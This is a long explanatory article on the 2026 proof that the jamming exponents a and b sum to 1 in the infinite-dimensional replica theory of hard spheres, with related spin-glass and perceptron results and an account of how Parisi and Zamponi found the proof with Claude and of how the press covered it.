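Both solutions tend to 1 on the left and to 0 on the right, so δ tends to zero at both ends. If δ were positive anywhere, it would have a positive maximum, where δ′ = 0 and the equation gives δ″ = 2δ/c > 0. But δ″ can't be positive at a maximum. For the same reason, δ can't have a negative minimum. So δ is zero everywhere, and the two solutions are the same.

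The equation for f alone is less restrictive, because deriving it meant differentiating the equation for J twice, which loses the information that J tends to 0 on the separated side. It therefore has solutions in which f becomes negative and then returns to zero slowly, as t^(−c/b), or about t^(−0.59). In those solutions J goes to minus infinity instead of 0, so they don't solve the original problem. An argument that uses only the equation for f and its two end values therefore can't establish the lower bound.

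Uniqueness does not by itself show that the one remaining solution has f ≥ 0. But this too follows from the equation for J, by an argument that is not in either paper. The argument uses the rescaled slope u(t) from the perceptron calculation, which in the present units is tH + (c/2)J′. Since u′ = f, the bound f ≥ 0 simply means that u never decreases on its way from minus infinity on the touching side to 0 on the separated side. In these units the equation for u is

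(c/2)u″ = (1 − b)u + (cu − bt)u′.

At any point where u levels off, u′ = 0 and the equation reduces to (c/2)u″ = (1 − b)u. Because b is less than 1, u″ has the same sign as u there. The point must therefore be a minimum if u is positive and a maximum if u is negative.

Therefore u never decreases as it goes from minus infinity to 0. If it rose above 0, it would have to pass through a positive maximum before returning, and no such maximum can exist. If it turned downwards at or below 0, it would have to pass through a negative minimum before climbing back, which is also impossible. Because u never decreases, f is never negative.

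The lower bound thus follows from the same kind of reasoning about peaks and dips as the upper bound, applied to u instead of f. The proof that K is positive needs neither the Fisher–KPP equation nor the function F.

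## What the proof establishes about jamming, and what it takes as given

A positive K implies a + b = 1 and both relations that Wyart and his coworkers had derived from the mechanics of packings. If the fullRSB solution describes hard spheres in infinite dimension and has the scaling form that Charbonneau and colleagues found near jamming, then α = 1/(2 + θ) and κ = 2 − 2/(3 + θ) exactly.

In their introduction, Parisi and Zamponi write that this proves the "equivalence" of phase-space and mechanical marginality within the theory. That is a little too strong, because they show that phase-space marginality implies the exponent relations that mechanical marginality predicts, but list the opposite direction among the open problems. In their closing discussion, they write more precisely that the two notions "coincide at the level of critical exponents".

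### Why the agreement matters

Wyart's stability argument gives only the inequality α ≥ 1/(2 + θ). Equality was an extra assumption, but it follows from the infinite-dimensional theory.

Substituting α = a/b and 2 + θ = (1 − a)/(1 − b) into the inequality reduces it to a + b ≥ 1, since a is smaller than b. The 2014 toy model without J gives a rough idea of where on the curve a(c) this holds. At c = 0.4 it has α = 0.416, but stability requires at least 0.423. At c = 0.5 it has α = 0.519, and 0.409 would be enough. If c were too small, packings would have too few near-contacts to be stable, and if it were too large, they would have more than they need. Phase-space marginality selects the value of c at which they have just enough.

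Physicists care about this because the two arguments have different weaknesses, so someone who distrusts one now has a separate reason to believe its conclusion. Wyart's argument applies to ordinary packings in two or three dimensions, but it relies on estimates and assumes equality. The replica theory does not assume equality, but it describes spheres in infinite dimension.

Zamponi similarly told Physics World that the infinite-dimensional theory is "more abstract but mathematically rigorous", while Wyart's is built on more concrete physical notions but relies on some assumptions. "Rigorous" is a generous description, because although the theory is exact in the physicist's sense, Parisi and Zamponi list things about it in their own paper that nobody has proved.

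### What does not follow

The identity leaves one number undetermined. With a = (1 − c)/2 and b = (1 + c)/2, all three physical exponents depend on c alone:

- α = (1 − c)/(1 + c)
- θ = (3c − 1)/(1 − c)
- κ = 1 + c

Physicists still have to calculate c numerically because nobody has a formula for it. Franz and colleagues expect the exponents to be irrational.

The proof also does not show that pressure just beyond the jamming transition rises in proportion to the distance from it, a relation Franz and colleagues could not derive. For the perceptron, they did derive that the energy there is proportional to the square of the pressure, and the number of surplus contacts to the square root of the pressure. The well-known rule that surplus contacts grow as the square root of the extra density combines this result for contacts with the underived relation for pressure, so in their treatment it still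 rests partly on numerical solutions.

The proof also establishes nothing about two or three dimensions. The exponents measured there agree with the theory, but the proof does not explain why. Charbonneau and colleagues suggested a way to extend their calculation approximately to finite dimensions, but an approximation can't show that an identity holds exactly.

### From spheres to the equations

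Parisi and Zamponi start from the equations for J and p₁, the relation b = (1 + c)/2 and the condition D = 2N. The rest of the argument uses only ordinary calculus and some standard facts about differential equations. The unproved steps are in the earlier derivation of these equations from the system of spheres.

The earliest is the replica method itself, which treats the number of copies of a packing as a quantity that can shrink to zero. Parisi and Zamponi then name three further things that they take as given:

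- The fullRSB profile γ(y) exists and is unique. Computers find a solution that looks continuous, but nobody has proved that the three coupled flow equations have one.
- Near jamming, the solution has the scaling form with a single matching region. Charbonneau and colleagues justified this by physical reasoning and checked it numerically. A mathematician would want it derived as an expansion at large y, with bounds on the errors.
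- The function F(y, h) converges to f(t) in the matching region. If it didn't, the equations for J and p₁ would still have solutions, but these would not describe packings.

Parisi and Zamponi use the convergence of F twice, the second time to show that f is never negative. The argument from the equation for J alone makes that second use unnecessary, but it doesn't establish the connection between f and the spheres.

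Physicists normally call a result proved if it follows exactly from equations they have good reason to trust. By that standard, a + b = 1 is proved. Mathematicians also want the equations themselves to be derived, starting from the volume of all arrangements in which no two spheres overlap. Parisi and Zamponi say this is beyond the scope of their paper. No correction, extension or reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

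### How long rigour took for the spin glass

The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick (SK) model, for which Parisi invented his hierarchy, shows how much work it may take to turn a physicist's solution into a theorem. The model consists of N spins, each pointing up or down, and every pair interacts with a random strength. Parisi's solution gives the free energy as the minimum of a certain expression over all probability distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. The minimizing distribution, called the Parisi measure, describes how similar two typical states of the system are. Aronow and Lopatto (2026) explain how to read the hierarchy from this measure in *Replica symmetry breaking at arbitrary depth*. A measure concentrated at one point means no hierarchy, one concentrated at k + 1 points means k steps of replica symmetry breaking, and one spread over a whole interval means fullRSB.

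Parisi published the solution around 1980. Francesco Guerra later proved that Parisi's formula bounds the free energy, and in 2006 Michel Talagrand published a proof that the bound is exact. Dmitry Panchenko extended the formula to a wider family of models. Chatterjee (2026), in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*, credits Talagrand with a decisive role in turning the subject into rigorous mathematics.

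But a formula for the minimum does not identify the measure that achieves it. Parisi and Zamponi write that in the SK model, rigorous existence of the fullRSB profile follows from the work of Talagrand and Panchenko. Talagrand and Panchenko's work justifies the formula, but it does not show that the hierarchy is continuous. When Parisi and Zamponi posted their paper in June 2026, mathematicians had proved continuity only for temperatures just below the transition, in Zhou's *Existence of Full Replica Symmetry Breaking for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* (2025).

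Lopatto (2026) proved the rest a few weeks later in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*. Without an external magnetic field, the Parisi measure fills an interval starting at 0 at every temperature below the transition. It has a smooth density on the interval and an extra concentration of probability at the upper end.

The main difficulty was to rule out gaps between the levels that belong to the measure. Lopatto used Γ(s), the mean square magnetization of a spin at level s of the hierarchy. At every level that belongs to the measure, Γ(s) = s and the slope of Γ is at most 1. Suppose there is a gap between two such levels, s₁ and s₂. Since Γ equals s at both ends, its average slope across the gap is exactly 1. But Lopatto showed that inside a gap the slope can only fall and then rise, so it is largest at one of the ends, where it is at most 1. The average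 slope must therefore be less than 1, which is a contradiction.

Once there are no gaps, Γ(s) = s on the whole interval, so its slope there is 1. Lopatto identifies this as the rigorous form of marginal stability. It corresponds to the condition Charbonneau and colleagues derived for spheres, that the replicon eigenvalue is zero at every level. Differentiating once more gives a balance between two averages, just as it gives D = 2N for spheres. A theorem now establishes for the SK model the kind of statement that Parisi and Zamponi had to assume.

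Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*, covers the limit of zero temperature. The measure has to be rescaled there because otherwise it would all concentrate at 1. After rescaling, it has a smooth density and fills the interval from 0 up to, but not including, 1. ChatGPT 5.6 wrote the proof, and Chen prompted it and checked the arguments. A computer has verified the main theorems in the proof language Lean, assuming seven results from analysis without proof. *FRSB in the SK spin glass* also gives an application of such theorems. Andrea Montanari had shown that a certain algorithm quickly finds nearly optimal spin configurations if the hierarchy has no gaps, and Lopatto's theorem removes that condition.

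Lopatto has since treated the model with an external field in *Parisi measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with external field* (2026), and *Upper deviations of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick free energy* (2026) cites an OpenAI preprint, dated 27 September, on the zero-temperature measure.

A continuous hierarchy can't be taken for granted in models of this type, because Aronow and Lopatto constructed, for every whole number k, a spin glass whose hierarchy has exactly k steps. If the hierarchy of hard spheres were finite, the condition D = 2N would have no basis. The numerical solutions strongly suggest that the hierarchy is continuous, but the methods that settled the SK model don't transfer directly because they rely heavily on random interactions, which hard spheres don't have. The only constraint on hard spheres is that they can't overlap.

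### The same equations in the perceptron

The proof applies to more than spheres. In *The simplest model of jamming*, Franz and Parisi (2015) fixed every particle but one. The free particle moves on the surface of a very high-dimensional sphere, among point obstacles at random positions, and must stay a minimum distance from each. This is a version of the perceptron, in which each obstacle rules out a small patch of the surface. As obstacles are added, the allowed region breaks into pieces before it disappears.

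Franz and Parisi found the same values of α and θ as for hard spheres, and reported that the equations behind them coincide. One can check this with the more explicit version that Franz and colleagues published in 2017. For spheres, in terms of the rescaled slope u = tH + (c/2)J′, whose derivative is f, the equation for p₁ is

ap₁ + btp₁′ = (c/2)p₁″ + c(up₁)′.

The perceptron equation uses a different variable, s, and a different slope, U:

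(a/κ)p₁ + (1/2)sp₁′ = (1/2)p₁″ + (c/κ)(Up₁)′.

Let λ = √((1 + c)/c), which is about 1.85. Substituting s = λt and U = λu and multiplying by κ, which equals both 1 + c and 2b, gives the equation for spheres term by term. The same substitution turns the perceptron's equation for U into the one for u.

That leaves marginal stability. In the perceptron it takes the form

c/(1 + c) = (1/2) · ∫ p₁(U″)² ds / ∫ p₁(U′)²(1 − U′) ds.

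The 2017 paper has 1 + U′ in the denominator, but its definitions require a minus sign. Since U′ = f and U″ = f′/λ, the right-hand side is (1/2) · (c/(1 + c)) · D/N, so the condition is again D = 2N.

All three ingredients are therefore the same, and the proof applies to the perceptron without change. The two models differ only in the distributions of larger gaps and stronger forces, which don't enter the proof. The proof covers any model whose fullRSB solution leads to these equations. Franz and colleagues conjecture that many problems with continuous variables and inequalities lead to them too, as long as the allowed region can break into pieces. They cite a test in which a generalized perceptron behaved as expected, but one has to derive the equations separately for each model.

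The simulations are less clear-cut. Franz and Parisi found gaps and forces compatible with the theory in systems of 50 to 400 variables, and the 2017 paper extended the force measurements to 1,600. *Scaling collapse at the jamming transition* (2015) also reports perceptron simulations, whose exponents matched those measured in sphere packings but "may not match the theoretically predicted exponents". System size could explain any mismatch, as it does for gaps in sphere packings. Either way, a mismatch would count against the theory's description of finite systems, not against the derivation of the identity from the theory's equations.

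The perceptron comes from machine learning, and Zamponi told Physics World that a neural network jams in the same sense when it has more data than it can classify correctly. But the identity applies to only some of these cases, because the exponents of hard spheres appear only when the perceptron's margin, which sets how strict its inequalities are, is negative. Machine learning mostly uses positive margins. With a positive margin, the allowed region stays in one piece, the system jams with fewer contacts than dimensions, and the density of small gaps follows no power law.

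The perceptron may be easier to treat mathematically than spheres, because its obstacles are random, like the interactions in the SK model. Mathematicians already understand positive margins well. For negative margins, *A Jammed Parisi Ansatz* (Winer and Herderschee, 2025) still says only that finding the jamming threshold "is believed" to require a fullRSB calculation.

### Why the converse is hard

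Parisi and Zamponi call it an interesting open problem whether the fullRSB structure can be derived from mechanical marginality, at least in infinite dimension. A model from the 2015 paper shows that having exactly enough contacts is not a sufficient starting point.

Franz and Parisi changed the perceptron into a random linear programming problem. The variables can take any real values, the inequalities contain additional random constants, and the aim is to maximize the margin. The allowed region is always in one piece, so there is no replica symmetry breaking. At the optimum, the number of contacts still equals the number of variables, as in a jammed packing, and the replicon eigenvalue is zero. But small gaps and weak forces both have finite, nonzero densities, which corresponds to α = 0 and θ = 0.

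These values don't satisfy Wyart's inequality, which requires α to be at least 1/2 when θ is 0, but the inequality doesn't apply because the problem is linear. A linear problem has no counterpart to the contraction that lets weak contacts destabilize a sphere packing, so the system can be stable without small gaps near its weak contacts.

In a commentary on the 2015 paper, Bruinsma concluded that physicists should replace the contact count with replica symmetry breaking as the criterion for jamming. That goes further than the example requires, since spheres and the negative-margin perceptron meet both criteria. But a derivation of fullRSB from mechanics would have to use more than the number of contacts. It would probably also have to assume that packings satisfy Wyart's inequality with equality.

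The linear problem also shows that the proof depends on phase-space marginality holding at every level of a continuous hierarchy, as it does for spheres. The linear problem has only one level, so although the replicon condition holds there, one cannot differentiate it to obtain D = 2N.

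## How the proof was found in conversation with Claude

The equations needed for the central step of the proof had all been in print since 2014. Parisi and Zamponi had made no progress in deriving a + b = 1 from them, and Parisi suggested asking an AI model. Live Science reports that he hoped for a fresh perspective. Avico (2026), in *Due fisici e un'intelligenza artificiale hanno risolto un problema matematico decennale*, writes that they took the problem up again as an ideal test for new AI models. Both can be true, but the second motive affects what one can conclude from the result, because test problems are not chosen at random.

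According to Physics World, the problem suited a machine because it was well defined, with a clear conjecture and a known numerical answer, and lacked only an analytical proof. Claude therefore started with the conjectured identity and had to find out why it was true. Any draft that arrived at a different relation between a and b would have been obviously wrong. The two equations also fit on a few lines, so Claude could work on them without rebuilding the theory of hard spheres.

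Parisi and Zamponi chose Claude because they considered it better at programming and mathematical reasoning than similar models. They don't report trying the problem on any of the others.

### The numerical work came first

Parisi and Zamponi say that in the first part of the conversation, Claude had to study the differential equations numerically and write a C++ program to solve them, so that the conjecture could be checked to high precision. Zamponi told Physics World that once Claude had reproduced the results from 2014, he and Parisi took the natural next step and asked, "If a + b = 1, can you prove why?"

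This order probably helped with the proof, even though its purpose was verification. A program that tests the identity can't use the identity to find c, so it has to use the marginal-stability condition D = 2N. That condition contains the function f, from which the proof builds its test function f(1 − f). So when the request for a proof came, the conversation must already have contained the equations for J and p₁, the condition D = 2N and the function f, which are all the central step requires. A model given only the equations for J and p₁ would have had to work out what else it needed.

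A working program also makes formulas easy to test. The relation c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K holds for every c between 0 and 1, so one can check it by calculating both sides for any c in that range. Parisi and Zamponi don't say whether they or Claude did this.

The 40 prompts include the numerical work, so the proof itself took fewer, but the paper doesn't say how many.

### A draft read on an aeroplane

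Parisi and Zamponi write that Opus 4.7 "essentially derived the proof by itself, with minimal supervision from us". Parisi sent the output, a LaTeX file, to Zamponi, who read it on a plane. Zamponi told Live Science that he saw immediately that the core idea was correct, and that this moment changed his view of what such models can achieve in theoretical physics.

In the paper, the "crucial idea" is to multiply the equation for p₁ by an appropriate function and integrate by parts. Zamponi credited the AI with the "core intuition" in an interview with Physics World, so the choice of function, f(1 − f), very likely came from Opus 4.7. It is not clear from the paper or these two interviews when the function appeared in the conversation, or whether the model tried others first. Because f(1 − f) is the only function of f that works, up to a constant factor, any earlier attempts would help show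 whether the model saw something about the structure of the problem or found the function by search.

### The errors in the first version

All the accounts agree that the first version contained errors, but they differ on how many and how serious. Parisi and Zamponi mention "some inconsistencies in an early version", which they pointed out and the model corrected by itself. Physics World describes the errors as minor but says the draft needed several rounds of refinement and checking. Live Science refers to "some errors that required revision", and Gizmodo says there were many. *Claude hilft Nobelpreisträger, zwölf Jahre altes Physikrätsel zu lösen* (Hochwarth, 2026) emphasizes how hard the two physicists had to check, and says in a heading that Claude did not supply a finished solution.

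These descriptions can all be accurate, since a draft can contain many errors that are easy to fix. "Inconsistencies" is the mildest and least informative of them.

The Chinese technology site 36Kr reported, for example, that Zamponi noticed an argument for why f can't be negative was false, and that Claude admitted a sign error. Parisi and Zamponi don't describe the mistake themselves, but their paper is consistent with this account. It has a short section on why the proof that f never exceeds 1 can't be mirrored to prove the lower bound, and papers seldom discuss failed arguments. The failure also depends on a sign, and with the wrong sign the lower bound would seem to follow in two lines.

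If this was the error, running the C++ program could not have revealed it, because the conclusion was true and only the argument for it was false. This is a drawback of asking for a proof of something everyone already believes. Comparing the result with the known answer can reveal a wrong conclusion, but somebody has to read the steps to find a mistake that still leads to the right one.

The error does not affect the calculation with f(1 − f), and no physicist would have doubted the identity because of it. But without the lower bound the proof is incomplete, since K might be zero. The repair was not trivial. The paper's replacement argument uses an equation from population genetics and is longer than the calculation with the test function.

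### Who did what

After Opus 4.7 had corrected the errors, Parisi and Zamponi used Sonnet 4.6 to refine some minor steps. They then asked the model to write down the proof, which it did "in mathematical language". They checked this draft too, edited it for accuracy and readability, and removed some passages they found obscure and unnecessary for the proof. The paper doesn't mark which sentences are Claude's and which are theirs.

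Much earlier, Parisi, Zamponi and three colleagues had derived the equations, found the condition that fixes c and noticed the identity. In 2026, Parisi and Zamponi chose the problem, set the order of the work, found the mistakes and decided when the proof was finished. Claude wrote the program, found the derivation, repaired it and wrote the first draft.

Two experts on these equations checked the work, but two slips remain in the paper. It gives a family of solutions to the equation for J, which has only one. It also describes the fall of f from 1 to 0 as "monotone", meaning that f never rises along the way, without proving this. Neither affects the result, and it isn't clear whether the slips came from the model's draft or from the editing.

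Parisi and Zamponi posted the full text of the conversations on Zenodo, a public repository for research data. Zamponi's reason was that if an AI sparks a genuinely new idea, its "thought processes" should be on public record. He also worries that language models encourage poor-quality, pseudo-scientific papers and so strain peer review. The jamming proof was relatively easy to check because its first reviewers had spent years on the problem and the main calculation is short.

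### Minimal supervision, or days of guidance

The Italian press gave a different impression of how independently Claude had worked. Zazoom's *Giorgio Parisi risolve un rompicapo fisico decennale con l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) summarizes Parisi's interview with the newspaper La Repubblica. In the headline, Parisi says that the AI had the idea but that he steered it. Zazoom also shows a headline from another newspaper, Il Fatto Quotidiano, which says that Claude would never have succeeded without days of instruction and guidance.

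The paper's phrase "minimal supervision" describes the derivation. The days of guidance may well refer to the numerical work, in which Claude learned the equations, the boundary conditions and how to find c, which would explain why the two accounts sound so different. As far as the paper and the interviews show, nobody told Claude which function to multiply by, but by then it had spent a long conversation working on the right equations.

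We don't know whether Claude would have found the proof without that preparation. A fairly easy test would be to give the same model the equations and the conjecture in several new conversations and ask for a proof immediately each time. Parisi and Zamponi don't report such an experiment.

### What can one case show?

Opus 4.7 found a short derivation that two leading specialists had missed for more than a decade, and one such success is enough to show that the model can do this kind of work. Anyone can check a proof without trusting the model or the people who used it, so doubts about the transcript or the press coverage don't change this conclusion.

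Parisi and Zamponi had one documented conversation with Claude, on a problem they had chosen for its suitability, so their case can't show how often this approach would work. Published cases in general are a poor guide to the success rate, because researchers who ask a model for a proof and get nonsense rarely write a paper about it.

The case also doesn't settle what kind of ability the model used. Bucci (2026), in *L'AI dimostra un teorema. Ma è il matematico a spiegare perché funziona*, offers an explanation that doesn't require special insight. A language model continues a text with probable text, and in mathematics the probable continuations include changes of variable, intermediate lemmas and choices of test function. When a new problem resembles families of problems in the training data, the model can produce a plausible move that nobody had tried in that setting. Bucci therefore thinks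 such models suit the exploratory phase of mathematics, where a wrong suggestion does little harm because people or computers can check it afterwards.

The jamming proof fits this description well. Multiplying an equation by a test function and integrating by parts is a textbook technique, but applying it to these equations with this function was new. The model can't simply have copied the 2017 argument for the identity, because that argument uses no test function. Zamponi thinks it doesn't matter whether this was pattern matching or creativity, since he and Parisi "could not see the path forward, and Claude did". That is a reasonable position for someone who wanted the proof, but it is less helpful for predicting which problems a model will solve next.

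In other cases from 2026, people and AI divided the work differently. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026) describes a proof that an amateur obtained from ChatGPT. The mathematician Jared Lichtman said it took an expert to sift through the output and understand what it meant. He and Terence Tao then shortened the proof. In September, *AI's solution of Conjecture 9.1* (Park and Talagrand, 2026) presented a proof of one of Michel Talagrand's own conjectures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated the paper's proofs entirely, and Park and Talagrand claim no credit for them. They wrote the text only as a service to other researchers and don't intend to publish it in a journal. Parisi and Zamponi, by contrast, published in a journal under their own names and disclosed Claude's part in the abstract.

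The AI had more trouble with Zamponi's next project, which concerns random sequential addition, a procedure that places spheres one by one at random positions. Unlike in jamming, the spheres never move once placed, and the process ends when no more fit. Physicists use the procedure to study the empty spaces in packings, and Zamponi relates it to the search for good error-correcting codes.

Here too the AI greatly speeds up writing and optimizing the code. But Zamponi told Live Science in July 2026 that he had to supply "the vast majority of the conceptual ideas", and concluded that human guidance remains indispensable, "at least in this case". He did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the model had a finished equation to prove in the jamming problem, but has no such target in a project whose main result is still unknown.

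## Why the answer was called simpler than expected

The word "simple" comes from the last paragraph of the June paper, where Parisi and Zamponi ask why they hadn't seen the proof themselves and answer, "Difficult to say." They write that they had been "looking for something deeper" and neglected "the conceptually simple case". They add in brackets that this case is hard to see because so many terms cancel. The articles in Gizmodo, Live Science and Physics World left out the part in brackets.

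### One physicist's statements in many articles

A press release accompanied the journal version on 1 July, and Lee (2026) quoted it the same day in the Gizmodo article *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*. In the release, Zamponi says, "The answer was right there, and we simply hadn't seen it." The release uses "simplicity" to describe the relation a + b = 1, not its proof. Researchers had been "convinced that some deeper structure of the theory lay behind its apparent simplicity".

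Over the next five weeks, journalists moved the word from the relation to the proof:

| Date (2026) | Source | What was simple, and in what words |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Parisi and Zamponi | The approach they neglected: "the conceptually simple case" |
| 1 July | Press release | The relation a + b = 1: "its apparent simplicity" |
| 1 July | Lee | The proof: "a surprisingly simple resolution" |
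| 5 July | Avico | Claude's basic idea: simpler than people had thought (in Italian) |
| 16 July | Live Science | The proof: "hidden directly within the equations themselves" |
| 7 August | Physics World | The proof: "far simpler" than what they had looked for |

The last of these is the only one in which Zamponi compares the proof with what he had expected. He told Physics World that he and Parisi had spent years looking for a complicated solution, when the real one was in front of them.

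Nearly all the information about the proof in these articles comes from Zamponi, the press release or the paper. Lee and Avico used the quotations in the release. Live Science and Physics World asked Zamponi their own questions and got fuller answers. None of the four articles quotes a physicist who was not involved. In Italy, La Repubblica interviewed Parisi. The interview's introduction, which Zazoom reproduces, describes Parisi and Claude as sitting down at a table, giving each other ideas and correcting each other.

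SISSA Medialab, which handles press relations for the journal, lists coverage in Spanish, Chinese, Indonesian and Kinyarwanda, among other languages. Most of these articles repeat Zamponi's opinion that the proof is simple, so their number isn't evidence of broad agreement. Zamponi is the right person to ask what he and Parisi had expected, but anyone can read the proof and judge whether it is simple.

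### Mistakes in the coverage

The most common mistake is overstating the age of the problem. Lee's headline has "decades-long" and Live Science's has "decades-old", although both articles date the relation to 2014. The problem had been open for twelve years, which is the figure in Hochwarth's German headline. One English headline on SISSA Medialab's list is almost identical to Live Science's but has "decade-old", so the error may have come from adding an "s".

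In the theory, a and b each have just one physical value, and these two values add up to 1. Changing c by hand and recalculating a and b gives a different sum. Several articles also say that a and b "always" add up to 1, which wrongly suggests that the two numbers vary while their sum stays fixed.

Franz and colleagues published a scaling argument in 2017 that gave a reason for the identity. The press release's claim that "no one could explain why it was true" overlooks this argument, as does Live Science's report that a decade passed without progress.

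Some articles also misdescribe who did what. Lee writes that Parisi and Zamponi built on Claude's suggestions to reach a more solid proof, but the physicists say that Claude corrected the inconsistencies they pointed out. Lrytas' *Dešimtmetį mokslininkus gluminęs galvosūkis pagaliau išspręstas* (2026), a Lithuanian retelling of the Live Science article, credits the key idea to Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 together, but Parisi and Zamponi used Sonnet only to refine minor steps.

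Such mistakes got worse as the story was retold. InternetUA's *ШІ допоміг закрити наукову суперечку, що тривала понад 10 років* (2026) is based on another Ukrainian report, which was based on Lee's article. Its headline announces the end of a scientific dispute, but there was no dispute, because everyone involved believed the identity. Its link to the new paper leads to the 2014 paper. The press release mentioned "errors", Gizmodo wrote "a lot of errors", and InternetUA wrote of numerous gross errors. InternetUA also puts "elegant and concise proof" in quotation marks, though the phrase appears nowhere in Lee's article.

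### What Parisi and Zamponi had expected

Zamponi and Parisi have described their expectations in three ways, which are not equivalent.

Parisi and Zamponi say they expected a "deep, hidden, direct relationship" between p₁ and J. If p₁ could be written in terms of J, the exponent a might follow from a formula instead of a numerical search. But no such formula could have produced the identity a + b = 1 without marginal stability, because the identity is false at every value of c except the one that marginal stability sets.

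Zamponi told Physics World that they had been looking for something such as a "deeply hidden structural symmetry". A symmetry is a change that leaves the equations the same, and physicists often find that one explains an exact relation between quantities that don't have simple values. The numbers 0.29213 and 0.70787 look arbitrary but add up to 1, so it was sensible to suspect a symmetry.

The third expectation was about physics. Wyart had started from the forces in a packing and derived relations that hold in the theory only if a + b = 1. Zamponi told Live Science that this suggested "entirely new physical concepts" were needed to both link the two approaches and explain the identity. A common cause was a natural guess, since two unrelated arguments gave the same answer to five decimals.

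All three expectations were reasonable, and the agreement with Wyart made it more reasonable to hope for something deep. Parisi and Zamponi already believed the result, but Zamponi says in the press release that they hoped a proof "would reveal some new understanding of the equations".

### In what sense the proof is simple

The proof needs no new physics. It starts from equations published in 2014 and contains no mention of forces, contacts or mechanical stability.

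The proof shows that the theory agrees with Wyart's relations, but it gives no physical reason why a flat direction in an abstract landscape should have the same consequences as a packing with barely enough contacts. Parisi and Zamponi leave open whether one can go from mechanical marginality back to the hierarchy of basins, and answering that may well take new concepts. They had expected one idea to both prove the identity and explain the link with Wyart's theory, but they could prove the identity without explaining the link.

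The technique is also standard. Parisi and Zamponi write that the general relation for test functions follows "trivially by integration by parts", which physics students learn in their first year.

The central step, the calculation that links the exponents to D − 2N, is also short. It takes up only about five of the paper's thirteen numbered lemmas, theorems, propositions and remarks. A reader who knows the test function f(1 − f) can check it in about a page of algebra.

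Finding it was much less simple. Before one does the algebra, nothing about f(1 − f) suggests that the terms with J′, t and the step function will all disappear. Someone who tried a different function and got a page of unknown integrals would have had no sign of being close. The older notation also made the factor 1 − f harder to spot. In the general form of the marginal-stability condition, which Parisi and Zamponi reproduce from the 2014 paper, the sum of a square and a cube appears where the new paper has f²(1 − f). The two expressions are equal, because the function in the older version is −f, but the factor is visible only after changing the sign and factoring the sum.

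The central step is only part of the published proof, which as a whole is too long to fit on a postcard. Parisi and Zamponi write that they "have to work more" to show that K is not zero, although they could have used a more elementary argument than the one they chose.

The proof is short mainly because it starts late in a long derivation. The condition D = 2N is equation 199 of the 2014 paper, the third in a series that began in 2012. Those papers reduce the problem of a box of hard spheres to two equations in one variable, and all the physics of jamming enters during that reduction. It is fair to call the result simple if that refers to the last step. A derivation of a + b = 1 that started from the spheres would be very long and would still have gaps by a mathematician's standards.

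The proof Claude found was simpler than Parisi and Zamponi had expected, but it could have been simpler still. Its central step also follows in a few lines from two equations in the 2014 paper.

### Whether the deep relationship exists after all

Parisi and Zamponi were partly right about a connection between the two functions. The awkward terms cancel because the equation for f, which comes from J, shares an operator with the integral relation for p₁. They don't mention this shared operator in the paper.

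This relationship can fairly be called deep, and it was hidden, at least by the notation. But it connects only the equations that the two functions obey. The paper seems to use "direct" to mean that one can calculate the first function from the second, and knowing that their equations are related isn't enough to do that.

A more direct relation does exist at the two ends of the matching region. It isn't in the paper, but it follows from the equations there. Far out on the separated side, the equation for J makes f a bell curve multiplied by a power of t:

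f ∝ t^(−(1−b)/b) · e^(−(b/c)t²).

On the same side, p₁ falls as t^(−a/b). The two exponents are equal exactly when a + b = 1, and both are then −0.41269, which is −α. Far out on the touching side, 1 − f is also a bell curve multiplied by a power of |t|, namely |t|^(−b/(1−b)). With the published value of b, this exponent is about −2.423, which equals −(2 + θ) if a + b = 1.

The two ends of f therefore contain both α and θ, even though f comes from J alone and defining these exponents requires p₁. Wyart's relation α = 1/(2 + θ) also has a simple meaning, because (1 − b)/b and b/(1 − b) are reciprocals.

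This match is a consequence of the identity, so using it to derive the identity would have been circular. The powers agree for only one value of c, and nothing at the ends of the matching region forces them to agree. Their agreement depends on the condition D = 2N, which compares two integrals over the whole region. The match might have encouraged someone looking for a hidden relationship between J and p₁, but it would not have proved one.

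The hunch that a common structure connects J and p₁ was right, but it was a mistake to think that one had to understand this structure before proving the identity. The calculation can be done without knowing why the terms cancel.

### Twelve years without a proof

The most direct explanation for why two leading experts missed a page of algebra for so long is in the paper: "We have not even tried to use this approach." Live Science describes them as revisiting a problem they thought they had tried exhaustively to solve. Both accounts can be true, because they could have exhausted every idea of one kind without trying another kind.

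They say they didn't try it because they expected something deeper. This is convincing because it also explains what they did instead. Someone who believes that an identity expresses a hidden symmetry looks for the symmetry. Multiplying by functions until something cancels would seem like a poor use of time, and even if it worked, it might not give the understanding they wanted.

Zamponi gave Live Science another reason, which was that Claude supplied mathematical training "just outside our usual domain". He thinks it "entirely possible" that a pure mathematician who works full time on such equations might have spotted the solution. This fits the second half of the proof fairly well, since it relies on maximum principles, which people who study diffusion equations use routinely and physicists who study glasses use much less often.

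It fits the central step less well. To obtain D = 2N in 2014, Parisi, Zamponi and their colleagues differentiated an integral that contains F². Doing the same with F in place of F² would have given them the missing half of the proof, but they had no reason to try it.

Researchers may also have felt little pressure to find a proof, because hardly anyone doubted the identity and a proof would not change the values of the exponents. Zamponi says that he and Parisi were "quite bothered" by the gap, but it is unclear from the paper and interviews how much time they spent on the problem during the twelve years it remained open. Outsiders had less reason to try, because they would first have had to find the two equations deep inside a long paper about glasses.

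Finally, hindsight makes the proof look easier than it was. When Zamponi says that the answer was right there, he is describing how it looked after he had read it. There are good reasons for choosing f(1 − f), but beforehand they would have helped only someone who had already decided to look among functions of f.

The best explanation is probably that the expectation was wrong and the calculation shows no sign of working until it is finished. Unfamiliar mathematics seems to have played a smaller part.

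### What commentators concluded about AI

Zamponi says they asked Claude whether it could prove why a + b = 1. As he quotes it, the question doesn't hint at a symmetry or a hidden relationship. If the rest of the conversation was equally neutral, the model was free to start with the most ordinary method, which Parisi and Zamponi had passed over. That freedom may have mattered as much as any mathematical skill.

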